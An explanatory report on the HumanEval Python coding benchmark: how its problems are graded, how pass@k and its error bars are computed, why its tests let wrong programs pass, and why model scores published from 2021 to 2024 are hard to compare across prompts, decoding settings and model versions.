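# HumanEval scores as a record of progress in AI coding, 2021 to 2024

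## What a HumanEval score measures

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that OpenAI published in July 2021 to measure how well language models write code. For each problem, the model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. The score is the percentage of problems the model solves. For about three years, most reports on new language models used this score as their measure of coding ability. The best score rose from 28.8% to above 90% in that time.

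*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HumanEval problems together with Codex, a family of models. OpenAI made Codex by further training its GPT language models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish source code.

### The problems and the grading

Chen and colleagues used problems written by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to exercises from many sources. They knew of more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competition site that had supplied part of an earlier benchmark. A model trained on such files could score well by recalling solutions. They conceded that writing the problems by hand did not guarantee that every problem was new.

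Chen and colleagues graded generated code by running it against unit tests, small programs that call the generated function on a fixed input and check its output. Developers commonly judge new code the same way. Researchers had mostly compared generated code with a reference solution as text, often using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. But two programs can look different and do the same thing, and a one-character error can break a program that matches the reference almost perfectly. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's solutions, the scores for correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

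Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, reprint one of the simplest problems, number 23. The model receives the line `def strlen(string: str) -> int:`, a request to return the length of the string, and two examples (the empty string has length 0 and `abc` has length 3). The body `return len(string)` is enough. The grading program then runs the finished function, under the name `candidate`, on three inputs:

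```python
assert candidate('') == 0
assert candidate('x') == 1
assert candidate('asdasnakj') == 9
```

A function passes a HumanEval problem only if it passes every test. One problem has three tests, but others have more, 7.7 on average, and most need more code. The first problem in OpenAI's published dataset is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its seven-line reference solution compares every pair.

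Running generated code can do harm, so OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine. The grading program *human-eval*, which OpenAI released with the problems, records each attempt as passed, failed or timed out, with no partial credit.

### From attempts to pass@k

A language model produces code one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. To account for this, pass@k is defined as the chance that at least one of k generated solutions to a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. Model reports usually quote pass@1.

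The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to generate k solutions and see whether any of them passes, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n for each problem (200, or 32,800 in all), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k solutions that contain nothing but failures. With k = 1 the whole expression reduces to c/n, the plain success rate.

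Suppose a model generates 10 solutions to a problem, 3 of them pass, and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five solutions, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those use only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. A simpler formula, 1 − (1−p)^5 with the success rate p = 0.3, gives 0.832. This is too low because it keeps the chance of failure at 7/10 for every draw, as if the same solution could be picked twice. When the five solutions must be different, each failure drawn lowers the chance that the next one also fails, from 7/10 to 6/9, then 5/8, and so on. Chen and colleagues proved that their formula is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and showed that the simpler one still gives low estimates when the number of solutions generated is more than five times k. OpenAI's program does not compute pass@k from fewer than k solutions, because no unbiased estimate exists in that case.

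The best temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, depends on k. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A low temperature works well for pass@1, which depends on the quality of a typical attempt. Pass@100 requires only one success in a hundred attempts, so a higher temperature helps by making the attempts more varied, even if the average attempt gets worse. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the best temperatures were 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Researchers can also use greedy decoding, which means generating one solution per problem at temperature 0. Pass@1 is then the share of the 164 problems solved.

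### The first results

GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, solved almost none of the problems. GPT-J, an open model whose training text included some GitHub code, solved 11.4%. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8%, and a version called Codex-S solved 37.7%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 21.4% |
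| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% (abstract: 11.4%) | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% (abstract: 70.2%) |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters scored slightly higher than GPT-J, so the amount of code in the training data mattered a lot.

The abstract and results table of the first paper on HumanEval give different values for two scores. The difference is trivial for GPT-J, but for Codex with 100 samples it is about two points, or more than three problems. Anyone copying one of these scores from the paper had to choose between two values.

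Codex-S is a version of Codex trained for exercises like HumanEval's. Ordinary Python files on GitHub contain classes, configuration and scripts as well as standalone functions, and Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch with HumanEval lowered Codex's score. They collected 10,000 problems from programming contest and interview websites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, put them into a format like HumanEval's, and trained Codex further on those that passed filtering. The nine-point gain is consistent with their suspicion. It also means that a HumanEval score partly reflects how closely a model's training resembles the exercise. Sampling settings affect the score too. At temperature 0.8, the same Codex-S solved 32.2% of the problems on the first attempt.

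The pass@100 column overstates what a user would get, because someone has to pick a correct solution from the hundred. HumanEval's tests identify the correct ones, but a programmer asking for a new function usually has no such tests. When Chen and colleagues instead chose, for each problem, the solution whose tokens had the highest average probability under Codex-S, 44.5% of the chosen solutions passed.

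### How precise a score is

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.61 percentage points. The choice of problems is a larger source of uncertainty, because another 164 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imagined pool. For pass-or-fail questions, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is then √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For HumanEval, this is about 3.7 points at a score of 67% and 2.3 points at 90%.

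A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score. For a model that solves 148 problems (90.2%), it runs from 85.7% to 94.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that such intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, not 95%. Near a perfect score, the intervals shrink towards zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. The Wilson interval, an older formula that the paper recommends, runs from 84.7% to 93.9% for the same score.

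Two models with published scores of 90.2% and 92.0% differ by about three problems. If the scores are treated as separate measurements, they would have to differ by about 6.5 points in this range to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that the required difference on HumanEval is 11 points near 50%, where the error is largest.

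A comparison can be more precise than this, because both models attempt the same problems and tend to fail the same ones. A hard selection of problems lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes little. Calculating the difference on each problem reduces Wang's 11 points to 8, and also averaging many attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Both methods require each model's result on each problem, which a published percentage does not include.

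Even with per-problem results, a gap of three problems between two single runs would not be statistically significant. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) still used the 164 problems to compare prompts and applied McNemar's test, which considers only the problems where two runs disagree. If the first run alone solves *a* of these problems and the second alone solves *b*, the test statistic is (*a*−*b*)²/(*a*+*b*), which must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. With a gap of three, the numerator is 9 and the denominator is at least 3, so the statistic is at most 3.

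All of this concerns ability on problems like HumanEval's. As Wang notes, someone who cares only about these 164 problems can ignore the sampling of questions and consider only variation between attempts.

### What a pass proves

A program passes a HumanEval problem if it gives the right output on a handful of inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines how often wrong programs pass. One of its examples is problem 58, which asks for the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The output happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's short test lists, so the function passed, but it fails when both lists are 6, 8, 1. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of code models, also includes a HumanEval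 problem whose test inputs are too short to catch a mistake. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports another wrong pass, found by hand, in a function that converts numbers to a different base.

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to find such cases automatically. For each problem, it gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and uses it to generate about 30 difficult new ones. A second program then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce roughly a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the generated code and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. For 83 of the problems, the researchers also wrote explicit conditions for valid input, so that no program would fail on a case the description didn't cover. The resulting benchmark,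 HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems with an average of 764 tests each.

This method depends on correct reference solutions, and 18 of OpenAI's were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution for a date-checking problem rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests had revealed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote and retested all the reference solutions.

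They then graded 26 models on both versions. Some of the results with greedy decoding were:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| InCoder, 6.7 billion parameters | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 |

The largest drop in greedy pass@1 that Liu and colleagues report is 23.1%. This is a relative drop, from 26 problems solved by InCoder to 20, or 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4 lost far more percentage points, and about one in seven of its programs that passed HumanEval's tests was wrong. These losses are not sampling noise of the kind described above, since the same programs were run on both sets of tests.

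The order of the models also changed. ChatGPT had tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beaten Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, but it fell behind both on HumanEval+. The evidence for any particular new ranking is much weaker than the evidence for the drops, because WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by only two problems and Phind-CodeLlama leads it by six. But the reordering does show that weak tests inflate models' scores by different amounts, so no fixed adjustment can convert a HumanEval score into a HumanEval+ score.

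The tests can also reject a reasonable program. Some problem descriptions are vague about which inputs to expect or how to handle unusual ones, and a model may interpret them differently from the test writer.

### What the problems leave out

The problems are also easy by a programmer's standards. Chen and colleagues compared some of them to simple interview questions, and expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to outperform their 12-billion-parameter Codex. Yadav and colleagues asked five postgraduate students with at least three years of Python experience to rate every problem. By majority vote, the students rated 84.8% of the problems easy, 14.6% medium and one hard. Five elementary topics, including basic mathematics and control flow, accounted for 72.1% of the set. The students found no problem mainly about object-oriented programming,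 trees or graphs, which are common in larger programs.

Success on short descriptions also does not carry over to long ones. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple text operations, such as converting to lower case and then deleting every third character. Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can manage two such steps can generally manage ten.

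Professional programmers also seldom start from a blank function with a complete description. Much of their work is reading other people's code, finding which of many files contains a fault, and fixing it without breaking the rest. HumanEval doesn't test these skills, but later benchmarks do. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes a general move from single functions to whole projects. Its main example is SWE-bench, in which a model must resolve real issues reported on GitHub in Python projects that span many files.

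## Assembling the record from model reports, 2021 to 2024

Developers publish HumanEval scores in the announcements, technical reports and model cards that accompany new models. Assembling the record means putting these scores in a dated table, then deciding which ones belong in the same series.

### How the score became standard

HumanEval was free to use and needed no human graders, and a single greedy run required generating only 164 short functions. Once a few developers had published their scores, it also offered figures for competing models, which a new test could not. HumanEval is the only coding test in the table where OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with other language models. *Claude 2* (2023), Anthropic's announcement of its second generation of chat models, also gives only one coding score, from HumanEval.

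Google's *Gemini* (2023) raises the concern that test problems had leaked into training data, and adds an alternative to HumanEval called Natural2Code, a set of Python problems that Google produced without using web sources. The paper's results table has HumanEval scores for eight of the nine models but Natural2Code scores for only four, two Google models and two OpenAI models that Google tested itself. Readers who wanted to compare Gemini with Claude 2 or Llama 2 therefore still had to use HumanEval.

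### The scores

Developers reported most of the scores below for their own models. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes coding models that Meta built from its general model Llama 2, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the next generation. Anthropic's scores for 2024 come from its reports *The Claude 3 Model Family*, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* and, for the October model, *Model Card Addendum*.

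Four scores are second-hand: those for Google's 2022 model PaLM, its code-trained version PaLM-Coder, the open coding model StarCoder, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Score published | Model | pass@1 | Base or chat | Stated setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | base | 200 samples per problem | Chen and colleagues |
| April 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion | 26.2% | base | zero-shot | OpenAI, second-hand |
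| April 2022 | PaLM-Coder, 540 billion | 35.9% | base | none | Rozière and colleagues, second-hand |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | not stated | zero-shot | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0% | base | zero-shot | OpenAI |
| May 2023 | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 33.6% | base | none | Rozière and colleagues, second-hand |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 71.2% | chat | none | Anthropic |
| August 2023 | Code Llama, 34 billion | 48.8% | base | zero-shot, greedy | Rozière and colleagues |
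| August 2023 | Code Llama - Python, 34 billion | 53.7% | base | zero-shot, greedy | Rozière and colleagues |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 74.4% | chat | zero-shot | Google |
| January 2024 | Code Llama - Instruct, 70 billion | 67.8% | chat | zero-shot, greedy | Rozière and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 84.9% | chat | zero-shot | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 90.2% | chat | zero-shot | Anthropic, second-hand |
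| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | chat | zero-shot | Anthropic |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 89.0% | chat | zero-shot | Meta |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 93.7% | chat | zero-shot | Anthropic |

Most of the results tables give no setting beyond "0-shot". It is also not always clear which model a developer tested. OpenAI identifies the GPT-4 in its table as the base model but does not say which GPT-3.5 model it tested. Rozière and colleagues copied the GPT-3.5 score and labelled it ChatGPT.

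### Copies, versions and dates

The safest source for a score is the model developer's own document, because copies can contain errors. Google lists Claude 2 at 70.0%, but Anthropic had announced 71.2%. Meta includes Gemini Ultra's 74.4% in a table of base models, although Google had labeled it as the score of a model with further training. Copies can also be out of date. In March 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's score from a year earlier, and acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4.

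Developers also update models without renaming them, so a table of scores needs the version of each model as well as its name. The score for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 71.9% in Anthropic's model card of March 2024 and 84.1% in its June addendum, which cites a report that Google issued in May. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two models, released in June and October 2024. The June addendum also lists 84.1% for a Llama 3 model that Meta was still training, based on a version saved on 15 April. The finished model scored 89.0% in July.

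Papers are also revised after they first appear. *Code Llama* was published in August 2023 with models of up to 34 billion parameters. Rozière and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter models months later and added them to the paper in January 2024. The abstract now gives the family's best score as 67%. Anyone who assigns that score to the paper's original date places it five months too early and would wrongly conclude that Meta matched GPT-4's published score within five months, when it took ten.

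OpenAI published GPT-3.5's score alongside GPT-4's in March 2023, but ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, had been available since November 2022. Dating scores by publication therefore makes the rise to GPT-4's 67.0% look sudden. Dating them by model release would spread the rise over a longer period, but would require knowing which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI tested. The table uses publication dates because they are easier to verify.

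### One table, several series

The most familiar series tracks the best score by any single model to date. It starts at 28.8% in July 2021, reaches 35.9% in April 2022 and jumps to 67.0% in March 2023. Claude 2 and Gemini Ultra raise it by about seven points over the rest of 2023, and four more records in 2024 bring it to 93.7%. The early part depends on whether Codex-S, which had specialised training, counts as a comparable model. It scored 37.7% in 2021, so if the series includes it, PaLM-Coder's 35.9% was not a record and the line is flat until March 2023.

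Among base models alone, scores in this table rise from 28.8% for Codex to 67.0% for GPT-4 and then stop rising. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 61.0% in July 2024, with a 95% interval that Meta puts at 7.5 points either side. All of the table's rise from 67% to above 90% therefore comes from chat models. In Meta's report, further training raised the score of the 405-billion-parameter model from 61.0% to 89.0%, and that of the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, from 37.2% to 72.6%. The later Claude, Gemini and GPT entries are all chat models, so the table has no base scores for the strongest systems of 2024 and does not show that base models stopped improving in 2023.

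Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, form a third series. StarCoder scored 33.6% in May 2023, Code Llama - Python 53.7% in August 2023, Code Llama - Instruct 67.8% in January 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B 89.0% in July 2024. The gap to the best published score at each date shrank from 33 points to 17.5, 6.6, and then 3.0. Part of that narrowing was inevitable because the leading models had few problems left to solve.

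This series is limited to models that people could download, so Unnatural Code Llama doesn't belong in it. Rozière and colleagues report 62.2% for that model, but it is not among the three variants they released. The series should include versions of Code Llama that other groups trained further, since some got better results than Meta's own. One of these, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, scored 73.2% in Liu and colleagues' tests, which is higher than anything Meta reported until Llama 3.

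Adding that score to the table would wrongly show WizardCoder-CodeLlama ahead of GPT-4, which is listed at 67.0%. In the tests that produced that score, GPT-4 scored 88.4%, 15 points above the open-weight model. GPT-4 has several published scores because testers used different versions and settings. A series should therefore use either developers' reports or one independent tester's results throughout.

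Scaffolds need a separate series. A scaffold is a program around a model that lets it test, revise or choose among several attempts, so its score measures the model and scaffold together. CodeT, for example, has the model write both solutions and tests, then picks a solution based on how the two agree. OpenAI lists CodeT with GPT-3.5 at 65.8%, almost 18 points above GPT-3.5 alone and two problems behind GPT-4. Two scaffolds from 2023 used GPT-4. Reflexion, which has the model review its failed attempts in writing before trying again, scored 91%, and LATS, which searches through a branching set of attempts, scored 94.4%.

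If the main series includes these results, it passes 90% in 2023, and no single model in the table ever beats the record. Without them, the first score above 90% is GPT-4o's in May 2024. The boundary between single models and scaffolds was becoming less clear by the end of the period, because OpenAI's o1 models, though not scaffolds, also do extensive computation before they answer. Anthropic left them out of its October 2024 comparisons because this made comparison with ordinary models difficult.

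### The end of routine reporting

In mid-2024, model reports still featured HumanEval scores prominently. In its June addendum, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a new standard in coding proficiency, as measured by HumanEval. The addendum also reports an internal test in which the model had to fix bugs or add features in real open-source projects. In July, Meta listed HumanEval first among the coding tests in its main results table.

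Anthropic shifted its emphasis away from HumanEval on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had checked, to describe the upgraded model's progress in coding, and never mentions HumanEval. Anthropic reported the HumanEval score in the accompanying addendum, several tables after the SWE-bench result.

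A possible reason is that a company with results like Anthropic's had little to gain from putting HumanEval first. The upgrade raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's HumanEval score by 1.7 points, or about three problems, but raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 15.6 points, from 33.4% to 49.0%. Some models also ranked differently on the two tests. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 88.1% on HumanEval, below the 92.0% of the June version of Sonnet, but it resolved 40.6% of the SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 33.4% for that version of Sonnet.

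The timing is less exact for the other developers. Anthropic's June addendum includes a HumanEval score for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its October successor takes the model's figures from Google's September release and leaves the HumanEval entry blank, which suggests that Google had stopped reporting the score by then. Meta still featured its HumanEval results prominently in July 2024. The last OpenAI model in the table is GPT-4o, from May. By early 2026, OpenAI had adopted SWE-bench Verified and then dropped it. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, dates the decision to drop it to 23 February 2026, when OpenAI said that training data increasingly contained the test's problems and recommended a newer version, SWE-bench Pro.

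Scores on SWE-bench Verified thus rose close to the maximum, much as HumanEval scores had. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces scores from below 2% on the original SWE-bench in October 2023 to 95.0% on the Verified set in June 2026. By September the best score was 97.00%, according to Kadam. At the leading model launches of 2026, developers reported Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE more often than other coding tests. DeepSWE consists of 113 long tasks in 91 software projects, with hand-written graders for each task. Another successor, LiveCodeBench, collects competition problems with their publication dates, so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data.

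### Who still uses it

Researchers continued to report HumanEval scores in papers in 2025 and 2026, mostly for models that were not the strongest available. These included base models and diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. Such models can score well below 90%, as the base version of Llama 3.1 405B did, so HumanEval can still show differences between them. Other researchers keep the model fixed and vary something else, as Jadhav and colleagues did with prompts.

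With strong models, even that use can mislead. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving the quality of generated code and used HumanEval+ to check that the programs still worked. Almost every technique lowered the scores of the two models that did best without any technique, in one case by 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique made a difference beyond the 95% interval. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, because the models had probably seen it in training and the strongest were scoring close to the maximum on it.

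Reviews from 2026 treat HumanEval as a link to older results. Kadam describes HumanEval+ as a "legacy" reference point and says HumanEval itself saturated earlier. Michels and colleagues put the best models at or above 95% and attribute most of the remaining failures to faults in the problems and tests. But they call the last HumanEval points in their chart consensus estimates, because no single published number exists for them. A recent model's score of 95% or more may therefore not come from a published test result.

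## Checking whether two scores can be compared

A HumanEval score depends on both the model and how the tester ran it, and a change in method can shift the score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### Decoding

For Codex, Chen and colleagues generated 200 solutions per problem and found a temperature of 0.2 best for pass@1. They also used nucleus sampling, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, also used 200 solutions and a temperature of 0.2. Meta used a temperature of 0.1 for its first LLaMA models and greedy decoding for Code Llama.

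Some testers tried several temperatures and kept the best result. Chen and colleagues tried three for GPT-Neo and two for GPT-J, both of which they compared with Codex. Liu and colleagues tried four for almost every model. This slightly favours the model, because the tester chooses the temperature using the same problems that produce the score.

Liu and colleagues ran most of their models both ways, so their results show how much the choice matters:

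| Model | Greedy | Sampled, 200 solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| StarCoder, 15 billion | 34.1% | 32.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 69.4% (temperature 0.8 only) |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 24.4% | 18.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion | 73.2% | 61.6% |

For most models, scores under greedy decoding and sampling differed by two points or less, but WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 11.6 points lower with sampling. It tied with ChatGPT under greedy decoding but trailed it by almost eight points with sampling.

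Independent testers can get nearly the same score when their methods match. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported 11.6% for GPT-J and 6.4% for GPT-Neo. In 2023, Liu and colleagues also generated 200 solutions per problem and took the best score from several temperatures, and they got 11.3% and 6.5%.

Time limits can differ too. The original HumanEval set-up allows three seconds by default for all of a problem's tests. Liu and colleagues instead gave each test four times as long as the reference solution needed, or 200 milliseconds if that was longer. A slow but correct function could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

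### The prompt

Testers can add their own text to the HumanEval problems. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested, including StarCoder, sometimes wrote an empty solution, such as `pass` or a comment telling the reader to insert code. To discourage this, they began each problem with an invented file name, `solutions/solution_1.py`, and a comment presenting what followed as the correct implementation of the exercise.

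StarCoder's score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, a gain of about 12 problems. The prompted run also used a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.2, but this probably contributed little, since StarCoder scored only 34.1% in Liu and colleagues' greedy run.

The added text did not help other models. CodeGen-16B-Mono, an open coding model of similar size, fell from 29.3% to 28.1%, though Li and colleagues gave it only the comment because it could not take a file name as a separate input. StarCoderBase, the model they had trained further to make StarCoder, barely changed. StarCoder's own gain did not carry over to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Rozière and colleagues list StarCoder's MBPP score as 52.7% without the added text and 49.5% with it.

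Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore cannot correct for a difference in prompts. The choice of prompt can also change which model ranks higher. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, at 36.0%, scores higher than StarCoder without the added text but lower than StarCoder with it.

Later chat models remained sensitive to the wording of prompts. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 prompts for HumanEval in four styles: plain requests, and prompts that assigned the model a role, appealed to emotion or specified the form of the output. GPT-4o averaged 79.8% across the 12 prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 76.4%. The models' published scores, 90.2% and 92.0%, are about 10 and 16 points higher and rank the two in the opposite order.

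Zhuo and colleagues also measured how often changing the prompt changes the result on a single problem. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If a model passes a problem with nine of the prompts and fails with three, the result differs in 9 × 3 = 27 of the pairs, or 0.41 of them. The average of this fraction over all the problems was 0.15 for GPT-4o, 0.14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.07 for Llama3-70B-Instruct. For GPT-4o, switching between two of these prompts would change the result on about 25 of the 164 problems. Many of those changes cancel out in the total score, so two prompts can give similar scores even though the model solves different problems with each.

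Chat models create a further difficulty because they surround their code with explanation. A base model continues the function it receives, so the tester only has to decide where to cut it off. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex when it began a new line with a word such as `class` or `def`, because it would otherwise go on to write more functions. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Liu and colleagues wrapped each problem in a short instruction and took the code from the marked code blocks in the answer. ChatGPT tended to repeat the problem description and explain its solution at length. On about 11% of the problems, it could reach the usual limit of 512 tokens before finishing the code, so Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for problems with very long descriptions. A tester who kept the lower limit could have recorded up to 18 failures unrelated to programming ability.

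The problems can also vary. Li and colleagues tested some models on MultiPL-E, a version of HumanEval prepared for translation into other programming languages. It reformats some examples and leaves out three problems. OpenAI's code-cushman-001 scored 30.7% on MultiPL-E's Python problems and 33.5% on the original set, while StarCoder scored 33.6% on both.

### Which GPT-4

The best-known mismatch in the record concerns GPT-4. The 67.0% that OpenAI published in March 2023 is for the base model, prompted zero-shot. The public used a version with further training for chat, and people who tested that version got higher scores:

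| Model | Tester | pass@1 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | 67.0% | base model, zero-shot |
| GPT-4, by May 2023 | a user | about 73% | chat model, own prompt |
| GPT-4, by May 2023 | another user | about 85% | chat model, different prompt |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Liu and colleagues | 88.4% | chat model, greedy, short instruction |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | OpenAI | 83.7% | chat model, zero-shot with reasoning |
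| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | OpenAI | 86.6% | same |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | OpenAI | 88.2% | same |

Part of the difference comes from prompting. The two users tested GPT-4 within three months of its release, and their scores differed by about 12 points. The first user reported adjusting prompts until the results roughly matched published figures. A reproduction made this way is weak evidence that a published figure is right, because the tester stops adjusting the prompts once the numbers agree.

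The effect of chat training is harder to isolate, because none of these tests ran the base and chat models with the same prompt. OpenAI found the base and chat versions of GPT-4 about equal on multiple-choice exam questions, but this may not hold for code. Training Code Llama to follow instructions raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter model from 36.0% to 42.7% but lowered that of the 34-billion-parameter model from 48.8% to 41.5%.

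Newer versions of GPT-4 explain little of the rise, because most of it had appeared by May 2023. OpenAI's three results for GPT-4 Turbo, all from the same set-up, differ by up to 4.5 points. The oldest result is lower than the score Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4 itself.

GPT-3.5's reported scores vary by a similar amount. OpenAI's report gives 48.1%, but Liu and colleagues measured 73.2% for ChatGPT. In spring 2023, one user got less than 50% through OpenAI's chat interface and 74% through a Microsoft service that let the model continue a text directly, so the interface alone seems to have changed the score by more than 20 points.

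These results would change the record for single models. If GPT-4 enters the series at 85% or 88.4% in 2023, Claude 2, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus set no records, and GPT-4o's 90.2% is the next record. Most of the steady climb from 67% to 85% in developers' reports would disappear. But replacing only GPT-4's score would be unfair to the other models, since independent testers might have found better prompts for them as well.

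In April 2024, OpenAI released *simple-evals*, a small collection of testing programs, to make the accuracy figures for its new models transparent. Its prompts give simple instructions with no worked examples (zero-shot) and let the model write out its reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought). OpenAI said that worked examples and role-playing instructions were left over from testing base models and chat models that followed instructions poorly, and argued that plain requests better reflected how people used the models.

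That is a reasonable argument for testing chat models this way, but the change makes the results less comparable with the 67.0% from 2023. It is also still unclear whether other companies' scores are comparable, because OpenAI copied them from the developers' reports and listed their prompts as "unknown".

Even for OpenAI's own models, a model's name is not enough to identify its score. The repository lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 91.0% and the August and November versions at 90.2%, the commonly quoted figure. For o3-mini, a later model that reasons at length before answering, the score depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. It is 94.5% at the low setting, 96.3% at medium and 97.6% at high.

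Code Llama's scores are similarly confusing. The table by Liu and colleagues lists one 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, and its score of 51.8% matches none of those Meta reported for the three variants of that size.

### Copied baselines

Developers who announce a model usually test it themselves and copy the scores of its competitors. The main results table of *Code Llama*, for example, mixes Meta's scores from greedy decoding with StarCoder's average over 200 solutions and OpenAI's score for the base GPT-4. Rozière and colleagues name the source of each copied score, so readers can look up the differences.

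In August 2023, the company Phind and the WizardCoder team each announced that they had trained Code Llama further and passed GPT-4 on HumanEval. Their models scored between about 68% and 74%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4. But the 67.0% was for a base model, while the new models had been trained to follow instructions. A user had already measured about 85% for the version of GPT-4 that people could use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which used greedy decoding and gave each of the three models a prompt suited to it, GPT-4 solved 25 more problems than WizardCoder-CodeLlama and 28 more than Phind-CodeLlama.

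The claim was weak even against 67.0%. Near 70%, the difference between two separately measured scores must be about 10 points to be statistically significant, and these scores differed from 67.0% by at most 7. WizardCoder-CodeLlama led only with greedy decoding, and scored 61.6% with sampling. Phind-CodeLlama scored above 67.0% with both methods.

The scores did not support the comparison in the announcements, but both were still strong results for open-weight models. Meta's own 34-billion-parameter base and Python models had scored 48.8% and 53.7%, and the two new models matched or came close to ChatGPT in Liu and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding.

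Surveys can spread such comparisons further. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code*, Zheng, Ning and colleagues (2024) compiled results from more than 130 works, including papers that introduced new coding models, and concluded that the best specialised models, such as CodeFuse-CodeLlama-34B, were better than GPT-4 at generating code. A ranking compiled this way depends on which GPT-4 score was copied into the original papers. Those scores range from 67.0% to 88.4%, so the choice could easily decide the order.

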